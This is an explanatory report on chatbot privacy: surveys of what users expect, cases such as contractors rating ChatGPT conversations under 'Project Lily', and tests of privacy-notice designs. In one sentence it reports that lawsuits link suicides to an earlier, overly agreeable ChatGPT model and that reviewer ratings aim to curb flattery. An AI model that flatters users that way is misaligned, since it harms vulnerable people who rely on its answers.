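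Judges decide many privacy cases by examining a policy's words and asking whether a reasonable user would have understood them as permission. A company could use the experiment to argue that ordinary readers take even vague text as permission, so a judge who finds the text too vague is protecting an expectation that few users had. A plaintiff could answer that readers who reached the same conclusion from two different texts did not get it from either. They assumed the company was allowed to act as it did, which isn't the same as agreeing to it. The plaintiff's answer seems better because it fits Strahilevitz's explanation and the readers' view that the practices were intrusive.

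Specialists don't interpret privacy policies consistently either. *What to do about privacy policies?* describes Chris Bradley's research on experts whom courts appointed to decide whether a company could transfer its customers' data, for instance in a liquidation. The experts disagreed about what even common, standard provisions meant.

Wording might still make a difference for chatbots. People in 2016 already knew Facebook and Google and had views about them. Users have less experience to draw on when they think about a company training a model on their conversations, so an explicit sentence about it might influence them more. Strahilevitz and Kugler's experiment did not test this.

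### What chatbot users expect

Surveys find that many chatbot users are sceptical about privacy. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American adults who used ChatGPT to rate statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral. On average, respondents gave 40 to the statement that their chats would stay private and 64 to the statement that they had privacy concerns about them. Answers varied widely, so a sizeable minority did expect privacy.

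The participants also classified 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, participants ranked these conversations above emails and social media posts and below texts and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed their health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% a legal matter.

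Tran and colleagues then used vignettes, which are short invented scenarios whose details the researchers vary at random. In every one, somebody had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven things:

- who received the conversations, from a hospital to an insurance company;
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China;
- the purpose;
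- which conversations the recipient got;
- whether the participant had been asked, told or neither;
- whether the conversations were anonymised;
- whether identifying details had been removed.

Each participant rated 30 scenarios for how appropriate and how concerning they were, which produced 9,000 pairs of ratings. The average scenario scored 38 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67 for concern.

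Only three details of the scenarios had a detectable effect, and the effects were small. Participants rated a scenario about 4 points less appropriate if nobody had told them about the collection than if someone had asked for their consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Even when the person had consented and the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details, the estimated score was about 41, still on the disapproving side of neutral.

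The researchers emphasise consent, but in their results informing people worked about as well as asking for their consent. The difference was 0.4 of a point, well within the margin of error. This is better news for companies than the paper's summary implies, since privacy policies are supposed to inform people. But it helps companies only if users receive the information, and the reading experiments suggest that most don't.

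Surprisingly, the study found no other effects. Participants judged sharing with a hospital no differently from sharing with an insurance company, and sharing for personalised advertising no differently from sharing to improve users' experience. The researchers based the scenarios on contextual integrity, which counts the recipient among its five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chats, or that they draw distinctions the scenarios did not capture. Fatigue is another possible explanation. The median participant finished the whole survey in 17 and a half minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds for each scenario and its two ratings, and probably much less.

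The scenarios also leave out the most common use of chats, which is training the company's own models. They describe sharing conversations with someone, which training may not involve. Elsewhere in the survey, participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history for more personalised answers (a score of 63 out of 100), but not their search history (35) or email (17). Offering a free premium subscription worth $200 a month hardly changed these scores. Users seem to accept that a chatbot learns from what they tell it, but resist giving it access to their other data.

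### Opt-outs, deletion and medical privacy law

People can be sceptical in general and still misunderstand particular settings. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK. Tao and colleagues report that only 7% of them, or about 15 people, had opted out of having their data used for training. Many also misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) also cites the survey as evidence that people make little use of chatbots' privacy controls.

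Users' mistakes about these controls are understandable, because opting out works differently on Gemini and Claude, and some copies of a chat can remain after the user deletes it. This makes the 7% figure hard to interpret, because it combines people who are content with the default, people who never found the setting and people who thought deleting their chats was enough.

Some users also misunderstand how the technology works. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, some people thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine. Interviewees did not understand that a model can memorise and later reproduce parts of its training data. Someone who pictures a search engine may expect the company to log a question, but would probably not expect a later model to repeat part of it to a stranger. According to Tran and colleagues, the interviewees still feared that companies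 would sell their chats to data brokers or share them with others.

People may also believe that medical privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot. The main American law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers doctors, hospitals and insurers. It does not stop apps that provide health information from selling users' data to marketers. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, only 18% of adults knew this, while 37% thought the law did stop such sales and 45% were unsure. The question was about health apps, so it doesn't measure how many people think HIPAA covers ChatGPT. But a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms resembles a health app, so people could easily make the same mistake about it. Marta, who thinks the company should treat her message about her tremor much as a nurse would, could reasonably suppose that the law requires it to.

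### Guessing what a message gives away

Companies advise users to leave confidential information out of their messages, which assumes that users can tell what those messages reveal. A model can often infer facts that a person never stated. Wang and colleagues, from the University of Chicago and Google, tested whether people recognize when a model can do this. They recruited 240 American adults online in June and July 2025 and showed each four short texts from a synthetic dataset. A model could infer one personal attribute from each text, such as the writer's age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes.

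Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, against 40% for random guessing. Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none. Location and relationship status were the easiest to spot. Occupation was the hardest, at 21%, which is worse than chance. One writer mentioned getting more respect from people after turning 30 for "driving them around," and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

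The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases, ChatGPT with a simple prompt in 50%, and Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information, in at most 24%. Many participants changed the phrasing but left the clue in place. One person rewrote a text about an MBA by deleting "career-wise" and keeping "MBA". Another replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which prevented the inference.

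These results probably overstate people's ability in some ways. Participants knew that the study was about privacy, and the researchers told them exactly which fact to hide, whereas real users have neither advantage. But the texts imitated online comments and were about strangers, and people might take more care over their own secrets. Marta could remove her supervisor's name from her message, but a reader could still learn from the rest that she does manual work, is in trouble with her manager and may be ill.

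### What surveys and vignettes cannot show

Asking people a survey question can create an opinion they didn't have before. Someone who has never thought about who reads their chats will still choose a number between 0 and 100 when asked. Vignettes are better for comparing how much weight people give to different details, but they present those details in a single paragraph to an attentive reader. They can't show whether the same person would notice a change in a settings menu or act on it.

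The samples are imperfect too. Tran and colleagues' sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the general population. Tran's and Wang's teams both paid people from online panels a few dollars to take part, and people who answer personal questions for money may be less protective of their privacy than others. The 2022 Annenberg survey used a random sample of households, but its overall response rate was 4.5%. Nearly all of these participants were American, so the findings may not apply to European users, who have different legal rights. The two chatbot studies with the most detailed figures date from 2025, before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, so they don't show how users have reacted to the ads.

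A survey cannot establish which practices are right. If most people came to tolerate advertising based on their symptoms, their predictions about how their data is used would change, but that might only mean they had given up objecting. Nissenbaum's theory concerns whether a norm is legitimate, and survey results are only part of the evidence for that.

### The privacy paradox

People say they care about privacy and then disclose personal information anyway. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and chatbot users appear to be a clear example. Most of Tran and colleagues' participants thought their chats were sensitive, and on average participants doubted that the chats would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health. According to Turow and colleagues, marketers conclude from such behaviour that people's actions reveal their real preferences, and that users give up data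 because they want personalised offers and services in return.

Some users are unconcerned. Wang and colleagues found that 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences, even after learning what the model could work out. People also get real help from chatbots, and it can be reasonable to give up some privacy for useful advice about a health problem.

But the marketers' account fits most people's stated views badly. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) found that most Americans did not think "data for discounts" was a fair deal. In the 2022 survey, 61% said it was not acceptable for a shop to build a picture of them from their data, even to improve its service. Turow and his co-authors offer resignation as a better explanation, meaning that people want control, believe they cannot have it, and go along. They counted 74% of Americans as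 resigned because these people agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to believe they had little. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) also found, in a separate survey, that Americans feel they have little control over how others use their data.

The evidence that resignation is widespread is stronger than the evidence that it causes disclosure. Turow and colleagues asked whether people would give their supermarket personal information in return for discounts. Of the 47% who said yes, 81% were resigned and 50% believed in trade-offs, and the researchers conclude that resignation is far more likely to be the reason. But 74% of the whole sample was resigned, including about 68% of those who did not accept the offer. At least 31% of those who accepted were resigned and also believed in trade-offs. Someone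 can feel powerless against marketers in general and still think a particular bargain is fair.

Others reply that people are misinformed and would behave differently if they understood what happens to their data. This argument is strong for specific data practices. People can't weigh the risk of a retained copy if they believe deletion removes everything, or the risk of an inference if they don't realise a model can make it. The argument is weaker for the general decision to confide in a chatbot, because Tran and colleagues' participants mostly suspected, broadly correctly, that their chats would not stay private, and they confided anyway.

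Contextual integrity partly resolves the apparent contradiction between users' privacy concerns and what they tell chatbots. Telling a chatbot about a tremor is a different flow of information from the company passing that message to a reviewer or an advertiser, so a user can consistently want the first and object to the second. On this view, disclosure shows only that the person wanted an answer. The company can reply that it offers the two together, and that users who object to the second can go elsewhere or change their settings. The strength of that reply depends on whether the alternatives are real and whether users can find them.

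What could help depends on which explanation is correct. Better information would help misinformed users, but it might not help resigned ones, who may already know enough to expect the worst. The 2022 survey provides some evidence that knowledge and resignation go together. People with more education scored higher on the knowledge questions and were also more likely to be resigned: 84% of those with postgraduate education were, compared with 70% of those with no more than a high school education.

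## Where have products departed from what users expected?

Most of the documented cases come from journalists, usually after a worker leaks documents or someone finds private chats in a public place. Journalists report what surprises people, so press exposés over-represent dramatic cases and say nothing about how often products depart from what users expect. They do show how it happens. The cases below involve four kinds of failure:

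- **Undisclosed.** The company did not tell users about the practice. Before 2019, the makers of voice assistants did not make clear that people listened to recordings.
- **Disclosed but not noticed.** The company explained the practice, but users missed the explanation. Examples are the shared ChatGPT conversations that turned up in Google and, for the most part, Project Lily, in which contractors scored real ChatGPT conversations.
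- **Disclosed in misleading words.** The company's wording suggested something milder, as it did with the public feed in the Meta AI app.
- **A setting that did something other than its label suggested.** ChatGPT's training switch, when turned off, does not stop all training.

### People listening to voice assistants, 2019

Amazon told Alexa users that it used their requests to train its speech recognition and language systems. Most people would take that to mean software learning from data. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon staff and contractors around the world listened to recordings, transcribed them and annotated them for the software. In July a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, some of which the device had made by mistake when nobody was speaking to it. Later that month another contractor told the Guardian that people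 who graded recordings from Apple's Siri regularly heard medical details and couples having sex.

The companies answered that they sampled very little. Google said people reviewed about 0.2% of recordings, and Apple said they reviewed less than 1% of a day's Siri requests. These figures were relevant to how much harm the practice did, but not to whether users knew about it. Apple then suspended the grading, apologised, and resumed it only for people who opted in. Amazon added a setting to opt out. Google asked users to confirm their choice again and told them that people might listen. That experience may be one reason Google's Gemini notice is now so direct about human reviewers.

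### Shared ChatGPT conversations in search engines, 2025

ChatGPT's share button creates a web link to a copy of a conversation, which the user can send to others. In mid-2025 the sharing screen had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text underneath that the chat could then appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default.

In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company searched Google for the part of the web address that shared chats have in common and found nearly 4,500 chats, including some about addiction, abuse and mental health. The technology news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000. The pages did not show account names, but some users had typed enough about themselves to be recognisable.

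OpenAI pointed out that users had to choose a chat and then tick a box before it could appear in search results. It still removed the option within about a day of the report, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI also worked to get the pages out of search results. Its disclosure had been accurate and close to the button, so the problem was mostly that people didn't notice it. Some users may have thought the recipient couldn't open the link unless the box was ticked.

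xAI had less of a defence a few weeks later, when Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with its chatbot Grok in search engines. Grok's share button had made them available for indexing without any warning.

### The public feed in the Meta AI app, 2025

Meta launched a separate app for its chatbot in April 2025, with a feed called Discover where people could see one another's prompts and the results. Meta said that nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it. To post a conversation, a user pressed a share button, saw a preview and confirmed.

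By June, reporters from several outlets were finding questions about tax evasion, court cases and medical complaints in the feed of Meta's app, some next to the person's real name and photograph. Nobody surveyed the people who posted, and a few were probably joking, but it's hard to believe that many meant to ask the public about a rash. In ChatGPT, "share" created a link that the user could pass on, so someone used to that meaning would have misunderstood the word in Meta's app.

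Meta replied that chats were private by default and that posting took several steps. It then added a warning that posts were public. The need for that warning is the best evidence that the earlier screens had not made this clear, so the episode was more a case of misleading wording than of user inattention. Meta's defence is that "share" and "post" have meant publishing on Facebook for two decades.

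### Project Lily, 2026

In September 2026, 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real user prompts. Contractors sometimes saw whole conversations. Their ratings were meant to make ChatGPT less likely to present itself as human or flatter users. Several lawsuits link suicides to an earlier, overly agreeable model.

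*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the scoring guide that contractors follow. The contractor reads the prompt and briefly summarizes what the user seems to want. The contractor then assesses four answers, marks at least three passages in each, explains what is good or bad about them, and gives a score from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) lists some of the rules. For example, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes something "as a chef". Reviewers flag only obvious factual errors, and separate teams look for threats of harm. One reviewer, who earned more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and contradicted each other.

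Commenting on at least twelve passages per prompt takes time, so hundreds of contractors can have read only a small fraction of the conversations from ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The number they read could still be large, and two users who filed a proposed class action that month put it in the millions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

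Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users knew that people were reading them. The person said no, and did not think users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is one insider's guess, but it is plausible even given the surveys that found ChatGPT users sceptical about privacy, because someone can doubt that a company will keep their conversations secret without imagining that it pays people to read them. OpenAI had also given users a different impression. Its post *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), about the newspaper's demand for 20 million chats, called them "your private ChatGPT conversations" and described planned features under which only serious risks would reach human reviewers. Careful readers would have seen that these features were only planned, but others could easily have thought they were already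 in place.

### What the contractors could see

The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it ran conversations through a privacy filter first. OpenAI has released a version of this filter for other developers. According to OpenAI, a small language model labels personal details in a text in a single pass, and software then masks whatever the model labelled. The model labels eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

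On a standard test that OpenAI had corrected for labelling mistakes, the model missed 2% of the personal details. Results depend heavily on the kind of text. In another test, a score that combines misses and false alarms was 54% until the researchers trained the model on a small amount of similar data, which raised it to 96%. Neither result gives the miss rate for Project Lily, because OpenAI uses a specially trained version for its own work.

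OpenAI says its filter is "not an anonymization tool" and warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and make mistakes when there is little context, especially in short texts. Tech Times UK reports that when 404 Media asked about Project Lily, the company acknowledged that sensitive details could get through, particularly in shorter chats. OpenAI also says that human review remains important for medical, legal and financial text. That is sensible advice for a hospital checking its own records, but it does not help here, where the filter is meant to protect users from a human reader.

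The filter's categories may matter more than its misses, because no category covers health, work or family life. If the filter worked perfectly on Marta's message, it would mask her supervisor's name but leave the tremor, the warehouse and the trouble over slow work. OpenAI could hardly remove those details, because a reviewer needs them to judge whether ChatGPT's advice was good.

Reviewers could also see a summary of the user's saved memories. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the summary appeared above the prompt and sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where in the world they might live. OpenAI probably included it because a reviewer cannot judge a personalised answer without knowing what ChatGPT knew about the person. But the filter removes details from the conversation under review, and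 the summary partly undoes this by adding details from others. A reviewer might learn Marta's occupation from her message, and her region and interests she had mentioned months before from the summary. She might have expected ChatGPT to remember these things for her benefit, but not that OpenAI would show them to a contractor.

### What OpenAI had told users about readers

404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first and, after the article came out, pointed to a help page, Constantin writes. Miranda concluded that OpenAI had never explicitly told users about human readers. That goes too far. On a help page about consumer data, OpenAI states that a limited number of authorised staff, as well as outside service providers, may access users' content for four reasons:

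- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to provide support or fix faults;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve the models, unless the user has opted out.

OpenAI says that it logs all such access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". It also discloses that it may send selected content to service providers for annotation, which is the kind of work the contractors did. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page, from three months before the exposé, already included the passage on human access.

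Users were unlikely to find OpenAI's page about human access to chats. The May 2026 version of the company's US privacy policy listed vendors such as hosting, customer service and payment companies, but not annotators. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, searched OpenAI's European policy and its help page about training the day after the exposé and found no sentence telling users that people read chats. A worried user would probably look first at that help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Its August version directed readers who wanted to know more about data handling to the privacy policy, the terms of use and a page for businesses, but did not mention the page about human access.

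News reports also differ over what OpenAI did next. *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the help page OpenAI cited had existed for at least two years, and that OpenAI updated its help page after the exposé without mentioning human review. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the passage on human access, unless the reporters were looking at a different page, such as the one about training. As of December 2026, that passage was still in place and still allowed service providers to read chats to improve the models.

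OpenAI therefore did disclose the practice, and Project Lily is best classed as a practice that users failed to notice. Critics can still reasonably argue that the wording was misleading. "A limited number" of staff with access "only as needed" sounds like an occasional check, and model improvement is listed after abuse, support and legal matters. Few readers would infer a standing programme in which hundreds of people score conversations. OpenAI could answer that a few hundred reviewers is a limited number for a product of this size, and that the warning about sensitive information was plain, although most users had no reason to open the page it was on.

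Other companies use reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review chats to improve its models. It said it does this for users who have the relevant setting on, after removing account identifiers. Meta's contractors had described similar work a year earlier. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limited the personal information contractors saw, but that those on personalisation projects could see some of it "in accordance with our publicly available privacy policies and AI terms".

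### What opting out did for older chats

The coverage of Project Lily included instructions for turning off "Improve the model for everyone", the training switch in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI says turning it off stops people from reading a user's future chats to improve the models. Staff and service providers may still read them for the other three reasons.

Opting out of training does much less for older chats. On its help page about training, OpenAI promises that "new conversations" will not be used once the user opts out. Someone who read about Project Lily on September 14 and changed the setting that evening had no assurance about anything typed before then. Deleting an old chat helps only if OpenAI has not already separated a copy from the account. Cornelißen adds that users cannot check whether a company honours an opt-out. He also thinks that chats from business accounts probably stay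 out of the programme, because OpenAI does not train on them by default, though he notes that there is no proof.

### A training switch with exceptions, 2026

The same switch is the clearest recent example of a setting that does less than its label suggests. A user who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" would naturally suppose that their activity no longer improves the model. In OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, the company lists several cases where this is untrue:

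| Activity | What happens with the switch off |
|---|---|
| Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation |
| Sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work | OpenAI may train on the content |
| Voice mode | A separate control governs sharing for training |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | A separate control governs additional context from the user's coding environment |

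Nobody leaked this information, and it has caused no comparable scandal. OpenAI says the Daybreak exception is meant to strengthen its protections against cyber misuse, and people who join that programme are more likely than most to read the conditions. Separate controls for voice and code also let users make different choices about different kinds of data. These are reasonable answers to the charge of concealment, but the label is still inaccurate, and users see it far more often than the help page.

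Deleting chats has also done less than people assumed. Until September 26, 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, even if users deleted them, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

Of the exceptions to the training switch, the one for feedback probably affects the most people. It applies when users do something that takes a second and looks like commenting on a single answer.

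## Which designs narrow the gap?

A line of text beside the thumbs-up button could tell users that one click may let the company train on the whole conversation. Designers have tried many such fixes on websites and phone apps, and researchers have tested some of them. Several designs help people find information when a researcher asks them to, but far fewer change whether people look for it on their own or what they disclose.

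### Shorter and simpler notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, law professors at the University of Chicago, tested whether short, plain privacy policies are a remedy for long, difficult ones. They used a survey on risky sexual behaviour, which they presented as research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. According to the University of Chicago Law School, each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, except for a control group, which saw a blank screen. All six versions made the same alarming disclosures, including that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies, and differed only in their drafting. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none.

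Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, reported that techniques for simplifying privacy disclosures had "little or no effect" on what respondents understood, what rights they expected to have or how much they were willing to share. Respondents were content whether they saw a policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had co-written a book against mandatory disclosure, and the two feared that readers would distrust a result that agreed with it, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Ben-Shahar (2017) added that a warning box modelled on food labels did not change behaviour either.

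The experiment is good evidence that better drafting does not make people more careful. It is weaker evidence about whether better drafting helps people who read the policy, since plain prose cannot help respondents who skip it. Careful readers also struggle, though: *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested 749 internet users on policies from six companies in three formats and found that they could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format.

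### Standard labels

A standard privacy label puts the same kinds of information in the same place for every company, as a nutrition label does for food. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed one for websites, with types of data in rows, uses in columns and a symbol in each cell. They randomly assigned 764 people to one of five formats: two versions of the table, a short standardised text, a full policy, or a "layered" policy, in which a summary links to the full version. Everyone then answered 15 questions about what the companies did with data (summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*, 2010).

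People given any of the three standardised formats answered more questions correctly than those given the full policy, and were 26% to 32% faster. The standardised text worked as well as the tables, so uniform wording seems to matter more than the table layout. Comparing two companies' policies was still difficult.

Apple introduced labels for iPhone apps in 2020, and Google followed with its own version in 2021. Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, summarise the research on them, which is mostly discouraging. The labels are often inaccurate, few people know about them, and people who try to use them get confused. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who interviewed ChatGPT users.)

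Researchers put Apple's privacy label into a colour-coded grid and tested it on 200 iPhone users. Half saw Apple's version and half saw the grid. Each person answered six questions about the game Candy Crush Saga and six about the payment app Venmo. With Apple's label, people got an average of 5.08 of the 12 questions wrong and took 10 minutes 59 seconds. With the grid, they got 2.68 wrong and took 8 minutes 28 seconds.

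Apple's label makes it hard to see what an app doesn't do. When asked whether an app collected location data for other companies' advertising, about 90% of people with Apple's label correctly said yes for Candy Crush, but fewer than 40% correctly said no for Venmo. The label lists only what an app does, so readers must search the whole list to find that a practice is missing, whereas the grid shows a grey square. Chatbot users have the same problem on a larger scale, because six companies' policies left many practices unspecified. A label with a fixed row for "contractors read chats" would at least make each company say whether this happens.

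The grid kept Apple's terms, and confusing ones such as "identifiers" caused many of the remaining errors. About 31% of participants misread one of the colours. The researchers also paid participants to study the labels, but almost nobody studies them before installing an app. The purposes in the test, such as analytics and app functionality, are broad enough to cover training a model without naming it.

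### Notices at the moment of disclosure

The timing of a privacy notice may matter as much as its wording. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, by Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, sets out the design choices, and slides by Schaub (2019) list six times to show a notice: at setup, just in time, when the context calls for it, periodically, persistently, or on demand. A notice can also block users until they respond or let them ignore it. Chatbot companies mostly use the setup screen and pages that users can open on demand. A just-in-time notice would appear when Marta attached a medical scan or clicked the thumbs-down button.

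Designers can present privacy notices in many ways, and tests of these designs have had mixed results. Phone apps must ask permission when they first need a user's location or photos, and the team that redesigned Apple's privacy label notes that privacy prompts have had considerable influence on users. *Bolder Is Better* compared notices behind a click, on a dedicated screen and within an app's existing screens, and reports that salient, concise notices raised awareness. But when Ben-Shahar and Chilton included a privacy notice in a survey about sexual behaviour, respondents answered the questions anyway. People can usually refuse a phone prompt with little consequence, whereas the survey respondents could only abandon the survey. A user who needs an AI product's advice about a tremor is in much the same position as those respondents.

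Companies also have a commercial reason to keep notices out of sight. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (American Marketing Association, 2023) reports a field experiment that varied the visibility of a privacy notice. Prominent, detailed notices could drive customers away, even when they contained nothing worrying. They helped when customers already had a reason for distrust, so they might drive away fewer customers from a chatbot company, given how many ChatGPT users doubt that their chats stay private. Adding a phrase such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" made the notices less off-putting. That is awkward for regulators, because companies benefit from adding words that give users no information.

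### Notices limited to surprises

A privacy notice wastes people's attention when it tells them what they already know, such as that an online shop collects their address. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Rao, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to find out what a notice is worth using to tell people. The researchers sent each of 240 Americans to one of 16 health, finance or dictionary websites for two or three minutes, then asked how likely the site was to engage in each of 17 practices. The questions were about what the site would do, not what it should do. Two annotators recorded what each site's privacy policy said, and the researchers compared these records with the participants' answers.

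About 32% of participants expected a site to let them delete all their data, but only 19% of the sites did. Another 48% expected partial deletion, which 12% of the sites allowed. Privacy notices could be shorter if they left out practices that people already expect. For example, participants' expectations matched Bank of America's policy on six of the 17 practices, so a notice covering only the other 11 would be 35% shorter than the full notice. Covering only the five practices that people wrongly expected the bank not to engage in would make it 70% shorter.

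Rao and colleagues warned that such notices needed to be tested on users. Gluck, Schaub and colleagues tested them in *How Short Is Too Short?*, which reports three online studies of notices for fitness trackers. Short notices did inform people. But removing practices that most users already knew about sometimes lowered awareness of those practices, and it did not improve awareness of the remaining ones. Readers may treat a short list as complete. Describing practices in a positive or negative light made no difference.

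This method would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Rao and colleagues left out search engines and social networks because people use them for so many things that it is hard to say what they expect. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and later asks it about a lump probably has different expectations each time.

### Rewriting a training clause

Suppose an invented chatbot company, with practices much like OpenAI's, has this sentence in its policy: "We may use the content you provide to maintain, develop and improve our services." A short notice that concentrates on surprises could replace it on the sign-up screen:

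> We train our AI on your chats. You can turn this off, but only for new chats. If you rate an answer, we may train on the whole chat anyway. Staff and contractors read some chats after our software removes the names it finds. Deleting a chat does not remove it from AI we have already trained.

It has 58 words, which take about 14 seconds to read. The table applies it to things Marta might believe.

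| Marta's belief | After the original clause | After the short notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Improving services" means fixing faults | The clause allows this reading | Gone |
| Only a machine sees her message | Unchanged | Gone |
| Opting out today covers last month's chat | Unchanged | Gone |
| Deleting a chat erases every copy | Unchanged | Partly gone; she still does not know about copies that reviewers have seen |
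| Nobody can recognise her without her name | Unchanged | Unchanged, and perhaps firmer |
| Medical privacy law covers the chat | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The notice corrects beliefs about what the company does. It can do little about beliefs concerning the law or what a message reveals, and the phrase about removing names might falsely reassure her. A sixth sentence could cover medical privacy law and a seventh the risk of being recognized from a message, but continuing to add sentences would turn the notice back into a policy. This is a small example of Nissenbaum's transparency paradox. The notice also still contains one "may", because the company does not promise to train on every chat that a user rates.

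### Temporary chats and memory controls

Several chatbots offer a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. *Position* lists ChatGPT's Temporary Chat among the ways to avoid training, but notes that in September 2025 OpenAI kept these chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google also kept copies of chats from Gemini's equivalent mode for safety monitoring, and xAI could see Grok's "private" conversations to moderate them. If Marta had used Temporary Chat, her message about the tremor would have stayed out of her history and out of training data. OpenAI would still have kept it for up to 30 days, and a court could have ordered the company to preserve it during that time.

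The names may lead users to expect more privacy than they get, though this is a guess from ordinary usage, not a measured result. "Temporary" suggests a chat that disappears when the window closes. People know "incognito" from web browsers, where it hides browsing from others who use the same computer but not from websites. Companies can answer that 30 days is temporary and that they need some record to investigate abuse. Even so, "Deleted after 30 days" would still be short and would leave less to infer.

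Memory controls are a more promising form of notice because they show users their own data instead of describing data in general. A user who finds "has a hand tremor" on the list learns a specific fact the product has stored about them, which a policy can't tell them. But the list is incomplete. Users can also connect other accounts to ChatGPT and Claude, and *Position* notes that the imported data is often scattered and that people must delete it by hand. The list also doesn't show who else can see the data, as the contractors on Project Lily could.

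Control can also make people less careful. In experiments summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found that people with more control over publishing their information worried less and were willing to reveal more sensitive things, even when this exposed them to greater risk. They controlled publication but not what others did with the information afterwards. A delete button that does not remove reviewers' copies might have the same effect, though the experiments did not involve chatbots.

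Companies could check whether their settings mislead people. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension and a survey to compare what 195 Facebook users thought their settings were with what they actually were. A similar study of chatbots could distinguish users who chose to allow training from those who wrongly believe they have turned it off.

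### Warnings about sensitive text

A chatbot could warn users as they type something private, but the available tools are best at recognising names and numbers. A warning built on OpenAI's privacy filter would flag Marta's supervisor but not the tremor. Tools that suggest safer wording are unreliable too, as the rewriting test by Wang and colleagues showed.

A better detector would show warnings constantly, because many conversations about health, money or relationships contain something sensitive. Ben-Shahar argues that people have become numb to warnings because there are so many, and one that appears every day in the same chat window would be easy to dismiss. Warnings would be more useful if they were rare and offered an alternative, such as moving the conversation into a temporary chat with one click. The detector should also run on the user's device, since otherwise the company receives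 the text before the user sees the warning.

### Asking a chatbot about privacy policies

Many users would naturally ask the chatbot what happens to their messages, but a model that answers from its training data will often be out of date. Based on the versions Tao and colleagues collected, OpenAI revised its policy roughly every ten weeks. Anthropic reversed its position on training in 2025, so a model trained only on earlier documents would wrongly tell users that the company does not train on their chats unless they opt in. A company can avoid this by having the chatbot look up the current documents before it answers.

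An independent model could also summarise a policy for the user. The researchers who redesigned Apple's label wrote in 2024 that tools for answering privacy questions were far from fully accurate. Models have improved much since then, and accuracy may no longer be the main limit. The researchers also noted that users must know what to ask, a problem that better models do not remove. Marta would have to suspect that contractors read chats before she could ask about it. The researchers also cited evidence that app labels address only about half of the questions people have, so labels and question-answering tools could each cover some of what the other misses.

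A summary also cannot be more definite than the policy it summarizes. In the study by Rao and colleagues, even trained annotators found about 40% of the websites' data collection practices unclear. If Google does not publish the share of chats its reviewers read, the best summary can only point out that the figure is missing. That would still help users, who rarely notice omissions.

### Defaults and dark patterns

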